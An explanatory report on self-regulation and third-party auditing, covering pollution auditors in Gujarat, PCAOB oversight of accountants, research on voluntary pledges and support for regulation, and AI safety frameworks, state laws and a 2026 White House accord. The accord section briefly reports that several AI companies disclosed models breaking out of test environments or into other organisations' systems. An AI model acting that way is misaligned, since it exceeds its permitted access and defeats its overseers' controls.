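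Assigning rating agencies could have stopped issuers from shopping for ratings, but it might also have protected bad agencies. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well unless someone measures its accuracy. The Senate investigators suggested that the SEC rank agencies by how accurate their ratings turned out to be.

Issuers kept paying for their own ratings, and regulators did not entirely stop relying on them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Progressive Policy Institute noted that the Federal Reserve was using ratings from the major recognised agencies to decide which corporate bonds it could buy. Shortly before the pandemic, two SEC advisory committees were still examining the issuer-pays model.

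### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the heavily industrial Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules had sensible safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

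Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
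- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a pool of research money.
- **Re-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

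To measure the auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the ordinary plants near the end of the second year. The engineers found 56% of pollution readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported nearly 85%. The auditors had therefore falsely passed about 29% of all readings, or roughly two-thirds of those actually over the limit.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

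Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at an ordinary plant, so the drop did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimated reduction, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

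More accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

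### Which parts of the package worked?

The experiment tested the four parts together because the sample was too small to test them separately and the researchers expected some of them to fail alone. The results therefore cannot show how much each part contributed. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, lenient auditors would attract clients even with occasional re-checks. If the fee did not cover proper measurements, random assignment would not make auditors take them.

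Of the new system's parts, the bonus for accurate auditing has the best evidence of an effect of its own. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary plants, interrupting a downward trend. The bonus probably caused the jump, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain it.

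The evidence for re-checks is more tentative. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms whose clients had recently been re-checked became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised engineers could visit those too. No separate estimate exists for random assignment or central payment. Higher fees alone probably would not have helped, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

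Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. But it ran for only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. Better auditors also cannot report on plants that avoid audits. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in the first year, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system.

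### Checking the auditors of company accounts

Public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Auditors regulated themselves for more than 50 years, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises.

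The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, as Thomson Reuters explains, so no audit firm can stop paying an inspector it dislikes. Congress also limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. But it did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had supported the idea.

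The best evidence that these inspections work comes from outside the United States. Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed on American exchanges. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but all three measures favoured the auditors open to inspection.

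The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the large audit firm EY, as chair (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

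That month, the PCAOB also published remarkably good results for the four largest audit firms. They appear in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) as the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion:

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the four largest firms |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
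| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

At EY the rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. The overall drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the firms may have improved, the inspectors may have become more lenient, or both. The article suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed some findings. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but not this one, and it dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the records that could settle the question are confidential by law.

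The PCAOB still acts against audit firms. In November 2026 it carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which could let the PCAOB inspect more of those audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). The plan could save time, but it would also give the firms some influence over which audits inspectors choose.

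### Remedies, from the strongest evidence to the weakest

1. **The full Gujarat package.** A randomised experiment found far fewer false reports and some reduction in pollution. The result comes from one Indian state, mostly from textile plants, and from pollutants that a second team could measure again.
2. **Public inspection of auditors.** Lamoreaux's comparison supports it, and so does the tentative evidence on re-checks in Gujarat. It can work while companies still choose their auditors, but a government can weaken the inspectors by changing their leadership or budget.
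3. **Pay for accuracy.** The jump in reported pollution in Gujarat is good evidence, though not experimental. A bonus also needs a reliable measure of accuracy, which is much harder to find for a judgement about a company's management than for the particles in its smoke.
4. **Payment by the users of the certificate.** The studies of credit ratings suggest that this reduces bias. But users can copy the results without paying, and some may want lenient results themselves.
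5. **Random assignment or central payment alone.** Either should weaken the incentive to please a client, but neither has separate evidence behind it. Franken's plan would have provided a large test of assignment.
6. **Certification of auditors and limits on how long they keep a client.** Gujarat already had both, along with the threat of decertification, when its auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings. They may help as part of a stronger system, but they clearly did not make those auditors honest.

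## Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law

Few companies will give up choosing their own auditor unless a law makes them, so most remedies for lenient auditing depend on legislation. But a voluntary scheme may reduce the demand for legislation. Critics accused Responsible Care of this, with little evidence that lawmakers had dropped any legislation because of it. Economists have worked out when voluntary action should succeed in forestalling legislation, and more recent experiments have tested whether people lose interest in regulation when companies act first.

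### Doing just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that citizens will campaign for a law only if they expect to gain more than the time and money they spend. Companies can therefore stop a campaign by improving their behaviour until the law would add too little to be worth the effort.

Suppose a strict safety rule is worth 10 to citizens, and they are certain to get it if they run a campaign that costs them 4. Campaigning then leaves them with a net gain of 6. If companies offer voluntary measures worth 5, citizens will still campaign, but measures worth slightly more than 6 will stop them. Companies gain too if these measures cost them less than the rule would. The measures deter citizens from political action by making them better off, whereas companies ordinarily deter rivals by making it less profitable to enter the market.

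In this simple version, voluntary measures cannot leave citizens worse off, because citizens would campaign for a law if the measures were worth less to them than a campaign. In practice, citizens could be worse off if officials would have acted without a campaign, if citizens misjudge the measures, or if a campaign is hard to restart.

| Situation | Citizens' gain without voluntary measures | Citizens' gain with them |
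|---|---|---|
| The simple version | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6.1 |
| Officials would have made the rule without a campaign, but drop it because of the measures | 10 | 6.1 |
| Citizens believe the measures are worth 6.1, but they are really worth 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The campaign disbands, restarting it would cost 7, and companies cut back | 6 | 3.1 |

If voluntary action prevents a rule, people who would never have campaigned for it can also lose the protection it would have given them. Companies have no need to consider these losses when deciding how much to offer.

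Companies can offer much less when a campaign is likely to fail. With an even chance of success, measures worth slightly more than 2 are enough, because a 50% chance of gaining the remaining 8 is worth only 4. If the chance is below 40%, companies don't need to offer anything. Makers of window blinds made their biggest improvements after the CPSC had started work on a rule, which is roughly what this reasoning predicts.

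Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This finding supports the idea that companies respond to political pressure, though members of these groups may also have complained directly to the plants. It does not show that the cuts prevented any law.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added timing to the theory and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A regulator may wait for companies to act, hoping to be spared the work of making a rule, while the companies may wait because they hope nobody will force them to act, and the harm continues in the meantime. In the example above, if the harm costs citizens 1 a year, a four-year delay costs them as much as the campaign they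 avoided.

Activists can also pressure companies directly, for instance through a boycott. In Egorov and Harstad's model, this option helps activists and hurts companies when there is no active regulator, but does the opposite when there is one. One likely reason is that the regulator leaves activists to do work it would otherwise have done itself.

### Leaders who want their rivals bound

A company that already takes expensive precautions may want a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite work by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò on companies that do more than the law requires in order to bring about tougher rules and raise their rivals' costs.

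Suppose a safety test costs the leading company $2 million a year and would cost its rival $5 million. If only the leader tests, it spends $2 million more than its rival. A law requiring both to test would leave it spending $3 million less than its rival, which improves its relative position by $5 million. The leader's own testing also helps persuade officials that the requirement is practical.

The public can benefit from this strategy, because a law stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But the leading company has a reason to ask lawmakers to require whatever it already does well, even if a cheaper measure would protect people equally well. SawStop's petition for a table-saw rule raised the suspicion that it was doing this.

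Companies that act voluntarily also take a risk. Dana and Nadler mention research by Lyon and Maxwell suggesting that regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they are willing to act. A company that expects this may prefer to avoid visible action.

Companies should therefore have more reason to forestall a law when their whole industry acts together, and more reason to want one when they have moved ahead alone. Neither theory shows how voters or officials react.

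### Six environmental issues

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran survey experiments on three groups that might demand environmental rules: 2,374 people affiliated with the bird conservation organisation Audubon, 1,708 members of the public, and a group of government officials. The surveys covered six issues, and the proposals included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

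Respondents first rated their support for a strict regulation on a 100-point scale. They then considered scenarios in which companies acted voluntarily. The scenarios varied in breadth (whether all companies or only half took part) and depth (how much the companies changed).

| Group | Support before the scenarios | Fall when all companies made deep changes | Fall when all companies made shallow changes |
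|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 20 | 14 |
| Public | 50 | About 10 | 10 to 11 |
| Officials | 39 | 11 | 9 |

Action by half the companies had little effect on support for regulation. When all of them made deep changes, average support among Audubon affiliates fell from 69 to 49, about the middle of the scale. This matters more than the smaller fall among the public, because committed activists are most likely to organise a campaign.

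Some loss of support is reasonable, because a ban has less left to achieve if every company has already made deep changes. More worryingly, shallow changes reduced public support as much as deep ones did, although they left far more of the problem unsolved. Audubon affiliates did distinguish between the two, but shallow changes still had 70% of the effect of deep ones. In Maxwell and colleagues' theory, companies have to offer citizens something nearly as good as what a campaign would win. These results suggest that a promise of shallow changes might be enough if the whole industry makes it.

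The baseline question showed how the same people changed their answers. But it also made it obvious what had changed between questions, and some respondents may have lowered their ratings because they thought they were supposed to react.

### Two studies that point the other way

In two studies, Dana and Nadler examined how a company's announcement that it had adopted a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free egg production, affected support for a law requiring it. The announcements could increase support, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), summarizing their own experiments in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe an earlier finding of this kind as a moderate increase in support, particularly among conservatives. Conservatives may be more willing to believe that a rule is affordable when a business has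 already adopted the practice it requires.

Differences in who acted and what the law required could explain the studies' conflicting results. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects when an entire industry acted, whereas an announcement by one company leaves its competitors free to carry on as before. A ban on all plastic packaging goes well beyond most voluntary measures, so those measures can look like a sensible compromise. A law requiring cage-free eggs would make other companies do what one company is already doing, so that company's announcement works more like an endorsement of the law.

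Kim and colleagues ran two further experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population. They registered their plans in advance and used real companies' publicity material instead of invented scenarios.

The first experiment measured support for bills that would require a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some were told that Coca-Cola supported such a bill, some that it opposed one, and the rest nothing about its position. (Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.) The pledges improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They did not make Coca-Cola's position on the bill more persuasive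 either.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce neonicotinoid use and about praise for those efforts from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, to make opposing it feel acceptable.

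Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not. This small increase may be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less. The links between these beliefs and support are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

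Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' scenario in which the whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had understood the scenario, support fell by less than two points, compared with about ten in the original study's public sample.

This is strong evidence against a large, general effect on public opinion, because the replication was bigger and used the issue on which the original effect had been greatest. But it did not include activists or officials. The original study found its largest effect among activists, and none of these later experiments retested that result.

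### Opinion on AI in 2026

Most Americans favour regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% want less. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

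When pollsters ask people to choose between binding and voluntary arrangements, most choose binding ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

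Many people also distrust rules the industry proposes for itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 adults said such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the same survey, 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release. That question did not mention costs, which probably raised the figure.

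But people who oppose company rules do not always want the government to act alone. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults which kind of organisation they would trust to manage powerful AI. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government or a private company. Navigator Research similarly found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI.

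Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment to measure how much it matters who makes the rules. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal combined three features:

- its purpose (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation)
- who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms)
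- its level (national or international)

The researchers varied these features at random to estimate the effect of each. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Having government authorities develop it rather than technology firms added only about 3 points. Americans preferred government authorities, but Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

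Who develops the rules had only a small effect, whereas the AI Policy Institute's poll, which had people compare government-led and company-led standards directly, produced a lopsided result. Most people seem to prefer government rules when asked only about that, but to care much more about the rules' purpose than about who develops them. A company scheme that looked serious about safety might therefore satisfy many people who say they want the government in charge.

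These studies measure what people prefer, but none tests whether people want a law less after companies act voluntarily. Support for AI regulation rose between December 2025 and October 2026 while companies were making new pledges to the White House, but it might have risen faster without the pledges.

The AI Policy Institute found that a milder option can draw support away from a strict one. 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres in their area when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with mandatory safeguards. But those safeguards were also a form of regulation, so the result shows that a moderate law can reduce support for a ban, but not whether a voluntary pledge could.

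No published experiment seems to have varied what AI companies do voluntarily and then measured support for an AI law. The closest is an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which measured support for a company's project rather than for a law. AI researchers imagined working at the company and believing that its most advanced model had experiences of its own. Their average support for the project was 0.54 if they read that there were safeguards against the model suffering, 0.52 if they read nothing about safeguards, and −0.60 if they read that there were none. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* did measure attitudes to AI regulation, but its experiment varied news about technology's effect on jobs, and average responses changed only modestly.

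Researchers could easily test this directly by telling a random half of their participants that every leading AI company had promised to hire outside auditors, and then asking everyone about a bill requiring audits. The result is hard to predict. There are few frontier developers, so a pledge could plausibly cover all of them, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects when the whole industry took part. But people who already suspect the companies' motives may discount the pledge.

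### From survey answers to legislation

Even a good experiment of this kind would leave out much of what determines whether a law passes. Voluntary action can prevent regulation without changing anyone's opinion. The CPSC, for example, has a duty to defer to voluntary standards regardless of what the public wants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more convincing when they lobby regulators directly, or lead activists to pressure companies instead of seeking laws.

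A fall in average support is also hard to translate into votes. A legislator whose support for a bill drops from 80 to 69 will probably still vote for it, while one who drops from 55 to 44 may not. The 11-point drop that Malhotra and colleagues found among officials could therefore mean many lost votes or almost none. Officials answering a survey also don't face pressure from lobbyists, party leaders and voters to take a side.

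The scenarios also leave out time. Respondents consider a voluntary programme for a few minutes and have to assume that companies will do what the scenario describes. In reality, they might learn years later that many companies had done very little, and then support a law more than they did at the start. A disaster can also outweigh the effect of any pledge, as the history of the 1938 and 1962 drug laws suggests.

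Finally, a large majority can have little influence on an issue that is not a priority for voters. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still consider it secondary to issues like inflation and the economy. Politicians may therefore be able to accept a voluntary scheme that most voters think is too weak, because few of those voters will choose a candidate over it.

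## AI companies' voluntary commitments and the laws that followed

AI companies have been offering American politicians voluntary safety schemes since July 2023. Some of what they promised is now law in California, New York and the EU. The US federal government still has only promises, the latest signed at the White House in September 2026.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to publish each model's capabilities and limits, and to help users recognise AI-generated images and audio. They also promised to share information about risks, encourage outsiders to report flaws,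 and do research. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap, to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. But the public cannot tell which, and this is a problem because nobody else enforces the commitments.

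In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written plan for severe risks. It lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, how the company will test for them, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. The companies in Seoul also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

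Each company chose its own limits, and some were lax about the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft in February 2025 and published its framework that August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google disagreed, and no body could settle the dispute.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues graded them on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only about 50%. The grades cover only the documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria are also demanding for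 such a young field. Still, the low scores matter because lawmakers were about to make these documents compulsory.

### Companies rewrite their frameworks

A company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes. The two companies that published frameworks first have both loosened an important promise.

| | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
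| Anthropic | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: no general promise to pause; a delay is likely only if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

OpenAI's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. In return, it promised more openness, including regular reports on the risks of its models.

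Both changes were partly a response to competitors. This is a serious weakness of voluntary promises, because companies are most likely to weaken them when competition is fiercest, which may also be when the danger is greatest. It is also an argument for a law, which would bind competitors too.

### California's first attempt

California came close to passing such a law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, its main requirements included risk assessments, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would also have needed an annual third-party audit from 2026, and no company had promised anything similar in 2023 or in Seoul.

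Industry pressure weakened the bill before it reached the governor. An early version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations objected.

The $100 million cost threshold could have made the law obsolete within a few years. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but it had no power to lower the cost threshold. According to the note, analysts expected the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could therefore have fallen outside the law because computing had become cheaper. Like OSHA's exposure limits, the cost threshold would have been a frozen standard, but it would have covered less of the danger as computing costs fell.

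Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those it covered, and raised concerns about states making separate rules. Neither objection depended on the companies' promises being good enough, so the veto is weak evidence that voluntary commitments prevented a law.

### SB 53 makes the framework compulsory

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party verification. The next bill, SB 53, covered all of these except third-party verification. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

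SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
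- what safeguards it applies and how it judges whether they work
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it uses third parties to assess risks
- how it handles risks from models it uses only internally

Much of this list was similar to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had in their frameworks. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but it found their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would hold other companies to practices that Anthropic already followed.

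SB 53 also went beyond those practices. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, or retaliate against certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

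But under SB 53, the company still decides what its framework requires. It must explain its thresholds, but no official has to approve them, and it can lower them later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Critics of SB 1047 had complained that it relied on developers to assess their own risks. SB 53 relies on them even more, because legislators removed an audit requirement. A July 2025 version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, even if it barely uses them.

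In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. It replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant in its framework, whereas under an ordinary safety law it would have been about what the state had required.

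That month, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its older safety policy. It had kept that policy as a voluntary one and published a separate document to comply with SB 53, so it could make the change without altering the legal document. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it files, but does not make all of the company's safety promises legally binding.

### New York follows California

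The New York legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 in that it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft required annual third-party audits, but legislators dropped that requirement before the vote.

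Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and added an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers and issue rules. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

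The office could be the most important difference between New York's law and California's. For now, each company writes its own framework, but if the office uses its power to issue rules, New York could tighten its requirements without waiting for the legislature.

The rewriting also shows how one state's compromise can shape another state's law. SB 53 was based heavily on what companies already did, and it then became the model for weakening a stricter bill. The industry had a good argument for making the laws similar, because similar laws are cheaper to follow than different ones, but the state that was willing to demand more made most of the changes.

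### The European code

The EU set binding duties first and then produced a voluntary code of practice to explain them. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The Act's harmonised standards for high-risk AI work similarly.

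The safety chapter of the code follows the Seoul approach. Each company writes a framework in which it defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. But the code restricts companies' choices more than SB 53 does. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months earlier, but by signing the code it agreed to consider manipulation, a closely related risk. Signatories must also send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information or changes.

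The code comes closest to the audit requirement that the American states dropped. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage leads to less testing instead of a later release.

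Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which Meta must still obey.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The company | The company | The company, for risks that include four named in the code |
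| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | Audits proposed, then removed | Audits proposed, then removed | External evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

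For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million under SB 53 and $300 million in the EU. The SB 53 fine alone would rarely make such a company delay a valuable model. The company might still take the law seriously because of the publicity, or because breaking its own safety framework would help someone suing it over an accident.

### The White House Accord

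On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets out four layers of control:

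1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
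4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.

The concern about hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The four layers closely resemble the arrangements for company accounts, where managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the company and a board committee oversees the process. But they include no public body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. The company also hires its own auditor, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. None of the layers involves publishing the auditor's findings.

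The external audit and the board committee are more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, which promised outside testing of models but no audit of a company's controls. But the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that its four layers include no limits on acceptable risk and no promise to hold back a model that exceeds them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised them before.

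Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties and, at first, no timetable. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European code. Without them, the Accord is harder to present as an industry-wide promise, the kind that reduced support for regulation most in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

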